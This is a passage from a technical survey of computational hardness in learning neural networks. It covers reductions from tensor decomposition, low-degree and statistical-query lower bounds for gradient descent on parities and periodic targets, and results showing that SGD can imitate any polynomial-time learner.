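The first part is close to $r$ and the last is never negative. To beat the constant by a fixed fraction, the learner has to make the double sum at least a fixed fraction of $r$. Its average neuron $v$ therefore needs a score

$$s(v)=\sum_{i=1}^{r}(w_i\cdot v)^3$$

that stays away from zero as $d$ grows.

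A true weight vector scores about 1. A random direction scores around 0.005 in absolute value when $d=10{,}000$ and $r=5$ million, which is too small to be useful. But a learner might look for a direction that aligns slightly with millions of true weight vectors and strongly with none, so that many tiny contributions add up to a good score.

Excluding such directions is the hardest part of the proof. A simple bound, which uses only the fact that the weights are spread evenly over all directions, works for $r\ll d^{3/2}$, but the theorem doesn't cover that range. For larger $r$, Mondelli and Montanari use the randomness of the weights. They cover the sphere with a fine grid of exponentially many points, bound the score at each point, and show that the total probability of failure over the grid is still small. Roughly, tiny alignments can add up to a score of order $\sqrt r/d$, which vanishes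 only if $r$ is far below $d^2$, and this gives the theorem's upper limit on $r$. In the example $\sqrt r/d$ is 0.22, which is not negligible, so the example only illustrates scale, while the theorem describes the limit of large $d$.

A network with noticeably lower loss than the constant therefore has at least one neuron $\hat w_j$ with $|w_i\cdot\hat w_j|\ge\varepsilon$ for some true weight $w_i$ and some fixed $\varepsilon>0$. Random guessing is unlikely to produce such a neuron when $d$ is large. In the example, the best alignment among all $r^2$ pairs of true and randomly guessed vectors would be about 0.08, and it falls towards zero as $d$ grows.

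If a polynomial-time learner could beat the constant predictor, one could use $T$ alone to generate labelled examples, run the learner on them, and read off its weight vectors, one of which would line up with a true component of $T$. Mondelli and Montanari conjecture that this is impossible. When $r\ge d^{3/2+\delta}$, they conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm that receives $T$ outputs, with probability at least one half, a list of $r$ unit vectors in which even one has a fixed alignment with a component. This is a stronger assumption than that no polynomial-time algorithm can find all the components. They defend it by noting that every known approach finds either all of them or none.

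The paper extends the argument to other polynomial activations and to non-random weights that are nearly perpendicular to one another and spread evenly over all directions. These versions assume that decomposing tensors of the matching order is hard, and they compare the learner with a predictor that uses only the length of $x$.

### Regression learns the same function

Despite the theorem, the regression that learns networks with squared activations also learns these networks in polynomial time, once cubic monomials are added. The target has about $d^3/6$ coefficients. Since the labels are exact, regression recovers all of them from about as many examples. Ordinary elimination takes time about $d^9$, which is polynomial but impractical at $d=10{,}000$, where there are $1.7\times10^{11}$ coefficients.

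Full distribution access makes it simpler still. For three different coordinates,

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,x_ax_bx_c\,]=6a_3T_{abc},$$

so the learner can read off the coefficients one at a time. These are correlational queries, and they do not need extreme precision. A typical answer in the example is about $2\times10^{-6}$ of the label's standard deviation, which is an inverse polynomial in $d$. Enough samples can therefore stand in for the oracle.

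Regression even returns the target itself, written as a list of coefficients instead of a list of neurons. The theorem is formally stated for a learner that returns a *function* from the class of networks with $r$ neurons, and read literally, regression does this with zero loss. The theorem holds only if the learner must return the network's weights, which the proof uses.

One can go further and write the regression solution as a two-layer network. For any three numbers,

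$$24\,pqs=(p+q+s)^3-(p+q-s)^3-(p-q+s)^3+(p-q-s)^3.$$

A cubic polynomial is a sum of about $d^2/2$ products of the form $x_ax_b\,\ell_{ab}(x)$, where $\ell_{ab}$ is a linear function, plus terms of lower degree. Each product takes four neurons, so about $2d^2$ neurons are enough if the learner may choose the output weights and the lengths of the weight vectors. A few more neurons correct the linear and constant terms. In the example, the total is about 200 million neurons, 40 times as many as the target has. Since the theorem requires $r\le d^{2-\delta}$, the ratio $2d^2/r$ always grows with $d$, so the lower bound does not apply to this construction.

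The theorem is therefore about compression. An efficient learner can predict the labels, including with a wide network, but under the conjecture it cannot find a network about as small as the one that produced them. This is close to a result on proper learning, but it is stronger than the NP-hardness of fitting a small network because it holds for random weights and Gaussian inputs. The same regression can learn any target whose activation is a polynomial of fixed degree, so hardness for improper learners on Gaussian inputs requires other activations, such as those in the ReLU networks of Li and colleagues.

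### What gradient descent does in this regime

Mondelli and Montanari also trained networks with $d=50$, the activation $\tanh(5t/2)$, and $r=50$, 350 or 2,500 neurons, which correspond to $d$, $d^{3/2}$ and $d^2$. They built the true weights from random sets of perpendicular vectors, drew five million Gaussian examples, and ran stochastic gradient descent with one example per step, averaging the weights over the run. They compared the trained network's error with that of the best predictor that uses only the length of the input, and measured how far each learned weight vector was from the nearest true one.

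The weights became harder to learn as $r$ grew from $d$ to $d^2$, and the networks predicted well only when they had found the weights. Random weights gave similar results. This agrees with the argument that good predictions require aligned neurons, which applies to $\tanh$ because it is an odd function. The reduction from tensor decomposition does not apply, since $\tanh$ is not a low-degree polynomial and the labels also carry information about higher-order tensors. The experiments tested only gradient descent, at one small dimension, on networks of the same size as the target, so they leave open whether a much wider trained network would have predicted better.

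### Why $d^{3/2}$?

The theorem is only as good as the tensor conjecture. Its basis is that algorithms have improved up to $r\approx d^{3/2}$ and then stopped.

The classical method, simultaneous diagonalisation, works when the $w_i$ are linearly independent, so that $r\le d$. It picks two random vectors $g$ and $g'$ and averages the tensor along each of them, which gives the matrices

$$M=\sum_i(g\cdot w_i)\,w_iw_i^{\top},\qquad M'=\sum_i(g'\cdot w_i)\,w_iw_i^{\top}.$$

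If $r=d$, the eigenvectors of $M(M')^{-1}$ are the $w_i$, and the eigenvalues are the ratios $(g\cdot w_i)/(g'\cdot w_i)$, which are almost surely distinct. Several algorithms that learn networks with independent weights rely on decompositions like this. But a $d\times d$ matrix has at most $d$ independent eigenvectors, so the method cannot separate five million components in 10,000 dimensions.

To get past $r=d$, researchers turned decomposition into a search for the unit vectors $v$ where the score $s(v)$ from the proof peaks, since its highest values lie near the true components. Finding the peaks of a cubic polynomial in many variables is hard in general, so they use the *sum-of-squares* method. It replaces the search with a larger convex problem that can be solved efficiently, then extracts the components from the solution. Ge and Ma (2015), in *Decomposing Overcomplete 3rd Order Tensors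 using Sum-of-Squares Algorithms*, handled $r$ up to $d^{3/2}$, ignoring logarithmic factors, in slightly more than polynomial time. Ma, Shi and Steurer (2016), in *Polynomial-time tensor decompositions with sum-of-squares*, reduced the time to polynomial. Ding, d'Orsi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast algorithm for overcomplete order-3 tensor decomposition*, covered the same range with plain linear algebra in time about $d^{6.05}$, whereas earlier fast algorithms had only reached $d^{4/3}$.

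A rough calculation shows why that place might be natural. Single out one component $w_1$ and treat all the others as noise. Their sum has entries of typical size $\sqrt{r/d^3}$, which is about 0.0022 in the example. Relative to this noise, $w_1\otimes w_1\otimes w_1$ has strength

$$\lambda=\sqrt{d^3/r}\approx447.$$

If the noise were independent from entry to entry, this would be tensor principal component analysis, a well-studied problem. Wein reports that the best efficient algorithms for that problem need $\lambda$ of about $d^{3/4}$, which is 1,000 here. With unlimited time, $\lambda$ of about $\sqrt d=100$ is enough, up to a constant factor. Solving $\lambda=d^{3/4}$ for $r$ gives $r=d^{3/2}$, and $\lambda=\sqrt d$ gives $r=d^2$. This calculation is only a heuristic, because the other components do not form independent noise.

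### Wein's lower bound

Wein proved a lower bound for the real structure. He considers algorithms whose output is a polynomial of limited degree in the tensor's entries, a family that includes many spectral and iterative methods. In his version of the problem the components $a_j$ have entries $\pm1$, and one of them is slightly larger than the others:

$$T=(1+\delta)\,a_1^{\otimes3}+\sum_{j=2}^{r}a_j^{\otimes3}.$$

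The algorithm must estimate $a_1$. Without the extra $\delta$, nothing would distinguish $a_1$ from the other components, so a single polynomial could not single it out.

When $r$ grows like $d^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha<3/2$, polynomials of degree proportional to $\log d$ recover $a_1$ with vanishing error. When $\alpha>3/2$, even polynomials of degree $d^{c}$, for some constant $c>0$, do no better than the constant estimate zero. The usual rule of thumb is that if polynomials of degree $D$ fail on a problem, solving it takes time exponential in about $D$.

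Most lower bounds of this kind show that an algorithm cannot distinguish structured data from pure noise. Proving this one took a new method, because a polynomial of degree four separates a random tensor with $r$ components from a Gaussian one as long as $r\ll d^3$, far beyond the point where recovering the components becomes hard. Wein instead writes each polynomial in the entries of $T$ as a polynomial in the hidden signs. Products of different sets of signs average to zero, so he can compute the size of any estimator exactly and then bound its correlation with the first entry of $a_1$.

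The result supports the conjecture but does not match it exactly. Mondelli and Montanari assume Gaussian components of equal length, whereas Wein uses $\pm1$ vectors and enlarges one of them. His explicit bound applies only when $r$ exceeds $Cd^{3/2}$, where $C$ is at least 513 even for polynomials of degree one. For $d=10{,}000$, this requires more than 500 million neurons, so the bound does not cover the example with five million.

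Noise is a more serious difference. Wein counts his theorem as evidence of hardness only for noisy tensors, while the conjecture behind the network theorem is about exact ones. He points out that his problem has a trivial solution when the tensor is exact and $\delta$ is not a whole number. The other components contribute only whole numbers, so the fractional parts of the entries reveal $a_1$. A little Gaussian noise on each entry makes this method fail. Nobody has shown how to exploit exactness when the components are Gaussian, but low-degree bounds are known to miss algorithms that depend on exact data. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) mentions lattice-based algorithms that succeed where low-degree polynomials fail but break down under a vanishing amount of noise.

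Researchers had conjectured that, for a broad family of noisy detection problems, no efficient algorithm exists if low-degree polynomials fail. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of this conjecture for algorithms that may take slightly more than polynomial time. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then refuted the standard version with a family of counterexamples. Wein's theorem still holds because it is an unconditional statement about polynomials, and it concerns recovery, whereas the refuted conjectures concern detection. But the failure of low-degree polynomials is now weaker evidence that every efficient algorithm fails.

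### Has any newer algorithm passed the threshold?

The algorithms that reach $r=d^{3/2}$ depend on random components. Recent progress has been on *generic* components, where an algorithm must work for almost every choice of vectors, however unevenly they are spread. Efficient algorithms for this case had only worked up to about $r=d$, until Kothari, Moitra and Wein (2024) raised the limit to nearly $2d$ in *Overcomplete Tensor Decomposition via Koszul-Young Flattenings*. They rearrange the tensor into a large matrix whose rank gives the number of components, and they prove that no rearrangement of the same style can get past $2d$.

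In 1977, Joseph Kruskal gave a condition under which a tensor has only one decomposition. Computing that decomposition in polynomial time whenever the condition holds was an open problem until Sivan (2026) gave an algorithm in *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization*. For a $d\times d\times d$ tensor, Kruskal's condition can hold only when the rank $r$ is at most about $3d/2$.

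With $d=10{,}000$, these two results reach about 20,000 and 15,000 components, while the algorithms for random components reach about a million. Neither of the two results applies to the range that the network theorem needs. *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures* (2026), also from November, still states that polynomial-time algorithms for random tensors of order three work up to nearly $d^{3/2}$ components. The conjecture has held up so far, and the evidence for it is a decade of algorithms that stop at the same point and a lower bound for one broad family of methods.

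## Which functions can gradient descent not learn?

The tensor conjecture is about every polynomial-time algorithm, and nobody knows how to prove such a statement outright. Gradient descent is easier to analyse. Without any unproved assumption, we can prove that gradient descent with gradients averaged over large batches fails to learn parities, periodic functions of a weighted sum, and some small two-layer ReLU networks. The proofs depend on the averaging, and with small batches and a specially built network, SGD can learn everything that any polynomial-time algorithm can learn.

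### Gradients are statistical queries

In Kearns's statistical query (SQ) model, the learner has access to the data only through averages of functions $\phi(x,y)$, here with values between $-1$ and $1$, each known up to an error $\tau$. Training uses data in much the same way. At the current weights, the derivative of the loss with respect to one weight is a function of the example $(x,y)$, and each step uses the average of that function over a batch. Training a network with $p$ weights for $T$ steps therefore takes $Tp$ queries. The answers are inexact because the average over a batch of $b$ examples differs from the true average by about $1/\sqrt b$, and because the computer rounds the result.

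Abbe, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning*, show when an SQ learner can reproduce training by mini-batch gradient descent. They clip every gradient entry to the range from $-1$ to $1$ and round it to a multiple of $\rho$. Training runs for $T$ steps on $p$ parameters, with $b$ samples per batch. If $b\rho^2$ is larger than a constant times $\log(Tp/\delta)$, an SQ learner that makes $Tp$ queries with tolerance $\rho/8$ can reproduce the training run, and its expected loss is at most $\delta$ higher. This works because the sampling error is then much smaller than $\rho$, so the average over the whole distribution can replace the average over the batch. An SQ lower bound therefore applies to this kind of training whatever the architecture, the initial weights or the loss.

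### How much a gradient reveals about a parity

Let $g$ be any fixed function of the input with $\mathbb{E}[g^2]\le1$ on uniform $\pm1$ inputs. It might be the derivative of a network's output with respect to one weight. The parities form an orthonormal basis, so Parseval's identity gives

$$\sum_{S}\mathbb{E}[g\,\chi_S]^2=\mathbb{E}[g^2]\le1.$$

There are $2^d$ subsets $S$, so the squared correlation of $g$ with a random parity averages at most $2^{-d}$. For $d=50$, the typical correlation is at most $2^{-25}$, or about $3\times10^{-8}$. Sampling error is larger than this unless the batch has about $2^{50}\approx10^{15}$ examples.

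With the squared loss, the labels enter the gradient only through such correlations. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add them up over all the weights. Suppose the target is a random member of a set $H$ of functions that are mutually uncorrelated and have average square at most 1. At any fixed weights, the gradient then varies from one target to another with a variance of at most

$$\frac{G^2}{|H|},$$

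where $G^2$ is the average squared length of the gradient of the network's output. For parities, $|H|=2^d$. The architecture matters only through $G$, so a wider or deeper network of polynomial size with gradients of polynomial size cannot make up for the exponential. The bound also covers losses that depend only on the product of the prediction and a $\pm1$ label, including the hinge loss, which they used in their parity experiments. At $d=30$, where their network of 300 hidden neurons stayed at chance, the signal is about $3\times10^{-5}$ and takes about a billion examples to see.

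The proof must also cover a learner that makes many queries and chooses each one based on earlier answers. Suppose the oracle answers every query as if the labels were fair coin flips. Since labels are $\pm1$, we can write any query as $\phi(x,y)=a(x)+y\,b(x)$. The coin-flip answer is $\mathbb{E}[a]$, and the true answer is $\mathbb{E}[a]+\mathbb{E}[\chi_S b]$. By the sum above, at most $1/\tau^2$ subsets have $|\mathbb{E}[\chi_S b]|>\tau$. For all other subsets, the coin-flip answer is within the tolerance, so the learner learns only that $S$ is not among those $1/\tau^2$ subsets. After $q$ queries, it has eliminated at most $q/\tau^2$ subsets. Its final hypothesis can likewise have correlation above $\tau$ with at most $1/\tau^2$ parities, so the argument also rules out weak learning.

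With $\tau=1/1000$, which corresponds to batches of about a million examples, one query eliminates at most a million subsets. For $d=50$ the learner needs about a billion queries. A network with a million weights makes that many in a thousand steps, so this count alone does not rule out learning. For $d=100$ the learner needs about $10^{24}$ queries.

### Is the noise to blame?

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) proves that gradient descent cannot learn random parities when it uses exact average gradients and adds a little Gaussian noise to the weights at each step. The result covers networks of polynomial size trained for fewer than $2^{d/10}$ steps, with the learning rate and the clipping range for gradients also below $2^{d/10}$. If the noise has variance at least $2^{-d/10}$, then for large $d$ the trained network predicts a random parity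 with accuracy below $\tfrac12+2^{-d/10}$.

Their proof compares this run with a run on uniformly random labels. The two runs differ so little at each step that exponentially small noise hides the difference. Noise this small would not harm other methods. For example, Gaussian elimination would still find the subset if the noise were added to the labels, because rounding them would remove it. Abbe and Sandon therefore attribute the failure to gradient descent itself, which averages over all examples and so mixes together the information in each one.

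These results concern a random subset, and an algorithm designed for one known subset can succeed. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network learns the parity of all $d$ bits. But if the initial weights of a fully connected network are drawn independently from one distribution, all input coordinates are equivalent at the start, so training does equally well on any two subsets of the same size. Abbe and Sandon use this symmetry to conclude that a network with random initial weights also fails on a typical fixed subset.

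Intermediate labels can remove the difficulty. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues drew images of 28 by 28 pixels, each with one straight line that slopes up or down. Each input was a set of $k$ such images, labeled with the product of their slopes, each written as $\pm1$. Any $k-1$ of the images give no information about the product. They trained one network on the product alone for 20,000 steps. It learned more slowly as $k$ grew, and for large enough $k$ it made no progress. A second network of the same design also received the slope of each image as a label during training, and it learned within 2,500 steps.

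### The SQ dimension

For $\pm1$ targets and a known input distribution, the *SQ dimension* of a class determines whether polynomially many queries suffice for weak learning. It is the largest $N$ for which the class contains $N$ functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most $1/N$ in absolute value. Parities have SQ dimension $2^d$, since all their pairwise correlations are zero.

If the dimension is large, learning is hard by the argument for parities, with small adjustments because the functions are only nearly uncorrelated. Conversely, if the dimension is $N$, we can collect functions from the class one at a time, adding a function only if its correlation with each one already collected is at most $1/(N+1)$ in absolute value. This gives at most $N$ functions, because $N+1$ would contradict the definition of the dimension. When no more can be added, every target in the class is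 either in the collection or has a correlation above $1/(N+1)$ in absolute value with a function in it. The learner queries the target's correlation with each collected function and returns the one with the largest absolute correlation, reversing its sign if the correlation is negative. This takes at most $N$ queries with a tolerance of about $1/(3N)$.

The SQ dimension counts queries and does not include the time it takes to build the collection, so a small dimension does not by itself give a fast algorithm. It also does not directly measure how hard accurate learning is. Parities on subsets of a fixed size $k$ have dimension about $d^k/k!$, which is polynomial in $d$, and gradient descent can learn them.

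Abbe and Sandon use an average instead of a maximum. Their *cross-predictability* is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn independently at random, which is $2^{-d}$ for parities. If gradient descent uses batches of $b$ fresh examples and adds noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, its accuracy on a random target is at most

$$\frac12+\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1b+\mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4},$$

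where $\mathrm{CP}$ is the cross-predictability and $J$ adds up the lengths of all the steps that training would take on coin-flip labels. For huge batches and parities, the bracket is tiny. For $b=1$ it exceeds 1, and the bound says nothing.

### Periodic functions on smooth inputs

Parities are defined on $\pm1$ inputs, but Shamir (2016) showed in *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* that the same problem appears with smoothly distributed data. His target functions are $\psi(w^*\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ has period 1 and $w^*$ points in a random direction. If $\psi$ is continuous and piecewise linear, a two-layer ReLU network can compute such a function on a bounded region.

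His simplest case is the target $\cos(2\pi w^*\cdot x)$ with standard Gaussian inputs. Let the model be $\cos(2\pi w\cdot x)$, so that the learner only has to find $w^*$ or $-w^*$. Working out the Gaussian averages gives the expected squared loss

$$1+\tfrac12e^{-8\pi^2\|w\|^2}+\tfrac12e^{-8\pi^2\|w^*\|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w^*\|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2\|w+w^*\|^2}.$$

Away from the origin and from $\pm w^*$, the loss is a plateau of height 1. The gradient term that points towards $w^*$ is about $3\times10^{-9}$ at distance 1 from $w^*$ and about $5\times10^{-35}$ at distance 2. In Shamir's two-dimensional example, the only critical points of the loss are a maximum at the origin and the two perfect solutions. Gradient descent still stalls on the plateau, even though there is no bad local minimum.

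The general theorem allows any differentiable model in place of the cosine, including any neural network. For Gaussian inputs and mixtures of Gaussians, the variance of the gradient over the random direction of $w^*$ is exponentially small in the smaller of $d$ and $\|w^*\|^2$, apart from a factor for the size of the model's own gradients. Suppose an algorithm receives every gradient with an error of up to $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the cube root of the bound on this variance. With probability $1-p$ over the direction, its output after at most $p/\varepsilon$ steps does not depend on $w^*$. For moderately large $d$ and $\|w^*\|$, $\varepsilon$ is smaller than a computer's rounding error.

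Shamir also proves a hardness result for a single fixed network on adversarially chosen inputs. The network sums a growing number of ReLU neurons with linearly independent weights and clips the sum to the range from 0 to 1. The result covers learners whose predictions stay the same under any invertible linear map of the inputs. Gradient descent is such a learner if the data are first rescaled to have identity covariance, a common preprocessing step. If random $K$-SAT formulas are hard to refute, no such learner can learn the network in polynomial time on every input distribution. As with random weights on arbitrary inputs, applying a linear map to the inputs is equivalent to changing the weights, so a learner that succeeded on one such network would succeed on all of them.

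### Small networks with wave-like outputs

*On the Complexity of Learning Neural Networks* (Song, Vempala and colleagues, 2017) turned the idea into a lower bound on the queries needed to learn small networks. The target function adds up an unknown half of the $d$ input coordinates and applies a periodic function to the sum. A two-layer network can build this periodic function from pairs of sigmoid neurons. With sigmoids of steepness $s$, the function has period $4/s$, and the network needs about $s\sqrt d$ neurons, up to a logarithmic factor. The coordinates are drawn independently from any log-concave distribution of variance 1, such as a Gaussian. Weak learning takes a number of queries exponential in $d$, provided that the queries do not change too sharply with the label and the oracle may err by as much as the sampling noise of about $s^2d$ examples. The same holds for ReLU neurons.

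Two different subsets each contain many coordinates that the other lacks. Those coordinates shift the sum by many periods, so the output for one subset is almost no help in predicting the output for the other.

They tested this with 50,000 training examples, $d=50$, 100 and 200, and networks with one, two or four hidden layers of $4d$ to $8d$ neurons. For each setting they kept the best result from several learning rates and batch sizes of 64 to 256. Once $s\sqrt d$ reached about 5, the trained networks did no better than a constant. The sum of $d/2$ coordinates has standard deviation $\sqrt{d/2}$, which at that point is about 0.9 of a period. Training therefore failed once the data covered more than roughly one period, at a far smaller $s\sqrt d$ than an exponential bound would suggest for such small $d$.

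This theorem does not cover batches much larger than $s^2d$, because it allows the oracle to err by about $1/(s\sqrt d)$ and averages over such batches are more accurate than that.

### ReLU networks and correlational queries

Vempala and Wilmes, in *Gradient Descent for One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (2018), proved lower bounds for learning polynomials on the sphere. According to Goel, Gollakota and colleagues, in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020), those bounds become superpolynomial only for functions that take superpolynomially many numbers to write down. The 2020 paper proved superpolynomial lower bounds for gradient descent on the squared loss that hold even for one-layer networks with polynomially many parameters.

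Goel and colleagues use standard Gaussian inputs, exact labels and two-layer networks with ordinary ReLU or sigmoid neurons. They choose a set $S$ of $\ell$ coordinates and give the network one neuron for each of the $2^\ell$ sign patterns $w$ on those coordinates:

$$f_S(x)=\sum_{w\in\{-1,1\}^{\ell}}\Big(\prod_i w_i\Big)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{w\cdot x_S}{\sqrt\ell}\right).$$

For two coordinates and ReLU neurons, the four terms add up to

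$$\frac{|x_1+x_2|-|x_1-x_2|}{\sqrt2}=\sqrt2\,\operatorname{sign}(x_1x_2)\,\min(|x_1|,|x_2|),$$

a softened parity of two signs. (With ReLU neurons $\ell$ must be even, because for odd $\ell$ above 1 the terms cancel.)

Flipping the sign of any coordinate in $S$ flips the sign of $f_S$. For any two different sets of the same size, some coordinate $i$ belongs to only one of them. Replacing $x_i$ with $-x_i$ leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged, flips the sign of one function and does not affect the other. The correlation between the two functions therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero.

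The number of such functions with $k=2^\ell$ neurons is the number of ways to choose $\log_2k$ coordinates out of $d$. For $d=1000$ there are about $4\times10^{10}$ functions with 16 neurons and about $2.6\times10^{23}$ with 1,024 neurons. Goel and colleagues also had to show that the terms in the sum do not nearly cancel, since a target close to zero would be easy to predict. They conclude that a learner restricted to correlational queries needs $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$ queries, even with a tolerance as fine as $d^{-\Omega(\log k)}$, where $\Omega$ means at least a constant multiple. This is more than any polynomial once $k$ grows with $d$. Gradient descent on the squared loss makes only correlational queries when the input distribution is known, so the bound applies to it for any trained network of polynomial size.

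*Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2020), independent work by Diakonikolas and colleagues, gives a stronger correlational bound for the same class. Goel and colleagues describe it as exponential in the number of neurons, whereas their own bound grows only like $k^{\log d}$.

### What real-valued labels give away

A learner that may ask arbitrary statistical queries can escape these bounds. Consider Gaussian inputs and a target that is the product of an unknown set $S$ of $k$ coordinates, $y=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$. Any two different products of this kind are uncorrelated, so for growing $k$ they are hard for correlational queries, just as parities are. But $y^2x_i^2$ has average 3 if $i$ belongs to $S$ and average 1 otherwise, so $d$ queries reveal $S$. For large $k$, rare huge values dominate these averages, and estimating them accurately takes many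 samples. Taking logarithms avoids this, because $\log|y|$ is the sum of $\log|x_i|$ over $S$. Goel and colleagues cite two SQ algorithms for learning orthogonal polynomials of this kind, and the later one takes time polynomial in $d$ and in the logarithm of the degree.

Their own ReLU networks give themselves away in the same manner. The function $f_S$ grows in proportion to the length of $x_S$ and treats all the coordinates of $S$ alike. A short calculation then shows that

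$$\mathbb{E}[y^2x_i^2]=\begin{cases}\left(1+\frac2\ell\right)\mathbb{E}[y^2] & \text{if } i\in S,\\[2pt] \mathbb{E}[y^2] & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For two coordinates, the average doubles when $i$ belongs to $S$, so $d$ ordinary queries find $S$ and therefore the whole function. The correlational bound is correct, but it implies little about gradient descent on other losses or transformed labels, which can detect this kind of information.

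The trick fails on parities because their labels are always $\pm1$, so $y^2$ is constant. Goel and colleagues use $\pm1$ labels to prove a bound against all SQ algorithms. They pass the network's output through an odd function such as $\tanh$ and draw a random $\pm1$ label whose mean is the resulting value. Any statistical query then reduces to a correlational one plus a term that does not depend on the target. Classifying noticeably better than chance again takes $d^{\Omega(\log k)}$ queries. For exact real-valued labels, the known general SQ bounds on Gaussian inputs require three-layer networks.

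### Small batches and fine precision

These proofs all assume that the learner sees only averages with some error. SGD in its original form uses one example per step, and one example's gradient can reveal the example itself. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD of this kind can imitate any polynomial-time learner. For every learning problem that some polynomial-time algorithm solves with accuracy $\alpha$, there is a network of polynomial size that SGD trains to accuracy $\alpha-o(1)$ in polynomially many steps, where $o(1)$ vanishes as $d$ grows. One can compute the network's initial weights in polynomial time without knowing the target. The result covers parities, and it still holds if every weight has an error of at most an inverse polynomial at every step.

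Abbe, Kamath and colleagues extended this to larger batches. Suppose the labels are 0 and 1 and the model is

$$f_w(x)=1-\Phi(x)\cdot w,$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is a list of yes-or-no questions about $x$. At $w=0$ the model always predicts 1, so only examples with label 0 produce a gradient. One step of gradient descent then writes into each weight the fraction of the batch that has label 0 and answers yes to the corresponding question. In a batch of $b$ examples this fraction is a multiple of $1/b$, so if the rounding error is below $1/(2b)$, the exact count is recoverable.

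The method can extract a single example from exact counts. Each example, including its label, is treated as a string of bits. The method queries how many examples in the batch begin with a given prefix and, for each later position, how many of those have a 1 there. If exactly one example matches, these counts give all its remaining bits. If several match, the method adds one random bit to the prefix, choosing 1 with probability equal to the fraction of matching examples that have a 1 in that position, and repeats the queries on a fresh batch. Extracting each example takes a number of queries proportional to $d$. The rest of the network can then run any learning algorithm on the extracted examples, including Gaussian elimination.

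SGD can imitate any learner whenever $b\rho<\tfrac18$, where $b$ is the batch size and $\rho$ is the gradient precision. At $\rho=1/1024$ (about ten bits), this allows batches of up to 127 examples. At that precision, the proof that SGD is no more powerful than SQ learning applies only when $b$ exceeds about a million times a logarithmic factor. Abbe and colleagues do not know what happens for batch sizes in between. Gradient descent on a fixed training set of $m$ examples can also imitate any learner that uses $m$ examples, if $\rho<1/(8m)$.

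Abbe and colleagues stress that the required networks look nothing like those used in practice. Their initial weights encode a program, and their activation function is a staircase of ramps that keeps those weights from drifting during training. Ordinary ReLU neurons would also work if some of the weights were frozen. The theorem doesn't explain why ordinary training succeeds, but it limits which lower bounds anyone can hope to prove. Goel and colleagues point out that an unconditional lower bound against SGD in general would prove $\mathrm{P}\neq\mathrm{NP}$, because if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time algorithm could learn every class of functions that small networks compute, and SGD could imitate it.

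So "learnable by a neural network" is well defined only once the batch size, precision, initial weights and architecture are specified. Gradient descent with large batches and coarse rounding cannot learn parity on any network, but with one example per step it can learn parity on a suitably programmed network. The case closest to practice is small batches with random initial weights, and theorems cover only special versions of it. Abbe and Sandon proved that SGD fails on parity if it stores each weight in about $\log d$ bits and updates far fewer than $d/\log d$ weights per step. They also proved that it fails when enough noise is added to the initial weights and the gradients, provided that the loss changes smoothly with the weights. For standard random networks without added noise, they conjectured that training fails if the target's squared correlation with the untrained network's output,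 averaged over the random weights, is smaller than every inverse polynomial.

### Hard targets without bad local minima

Shamir's cosine example has no bad local minimum, and Furman and colleagues found the same in a model that can express every parity. Their *tree tensor networks* replace neurons with small tables of trainable numbers, arranged in a tree. To compute the parity of $d$ bits, for $d$ a power of two, encode the bit 0 as the vector $(1,0)$ and the bit 1 as $(0,1)$. Each node takes two such vectors $u$ and $v$ and outputs a vector with entries

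$$\sum_{a,b}W_{abc}\,u_av_b,\qquad c\in\{0,1\}.$$

If $W_{abc}$ is 1 when $c$ is the parity of $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise, the node outputs the encoded parity of its two inputs. A tree of $d-1$ such nodes computes the parity of all $d$ bits, and other choices of $W$ leave out some of the bits. The model can therefore express every parity, so by Kearns's theorem, gradient descent on the average loss cannot learn the class in polynomially many steps.

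Many different settings of a network's weights compute the same function. Furman and colleagues call a setting *minimum-norm* if no other setting that computes the same function has a smaller sum of squared weights. They proved that if the network can express the target, every minimum-norm local minimum of the squared loss is a global minimum with loss zero. From any setting that computes the wrong function, a continuous path leads to a lower loss without the loss ever rising. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem on local minima. The minimum-norm condition does not restrict training severely, because gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps preserves it.

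Saddle points can still slow training down. If every entry of every table is $\tfrac12$, the network outputs $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$ on every input, which is the trivial predictor, and the gradient is zero. To correlate with the parity of all $d$ bits, each of the $d/2$ nodes at the bottom of the tree must depend on the parity of its own two bits. If the weights move by a small distance $\varepsilon$, the correlation is therefore a product of at least $d/2$ small factors. A downhill path from this point exists, but Furman and colleagues prove that moving a small distance $\varepsilon$ can lower the loss by at most $C\varepsilon^{d/2+1}$, where $C$ does not depend on $\varepsilon$. For $d=32$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is $C\times10^{-17}$.

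They also prove that at every critical point other than a global minimum, some table has less than full rank, so a smaller network could compute the same function. This shows that a flat saddle exists for a target known to be hard, but not that training from a typical start comes near it. The result on local minima can fail without its conditions. Furman and colleagues give examples with bad local minima when the target is not expressible, the loss is not the squared loss, or the connections do not form a tree, and other authors have found them in ordinary nonlinear networks. Even a proof that a network has no bad local minima does not show that gradient descent trains it in polynomial time.

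## Are shallow networks hard for every algorithm, even on Gaussian inputs?

SQ lower bounds don't rule out algorithms that read individual examples, so proving hardness for every polynomial-time algorithm requires a hardness assumption. On Gaussian inputs, such a proof also can't rely on hiding ciphertexts or clauses in the data. Between 2021 and 2024, the network depth needed for these proofs fell from four layers to two. The two-layer proof requires a little Gaussian noise on the labels. Nobody knows whether two-layer networks of polynomial size are hard to learn on Gaussian inputs with exact labels.

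### Turning bits into Gaussian inputs

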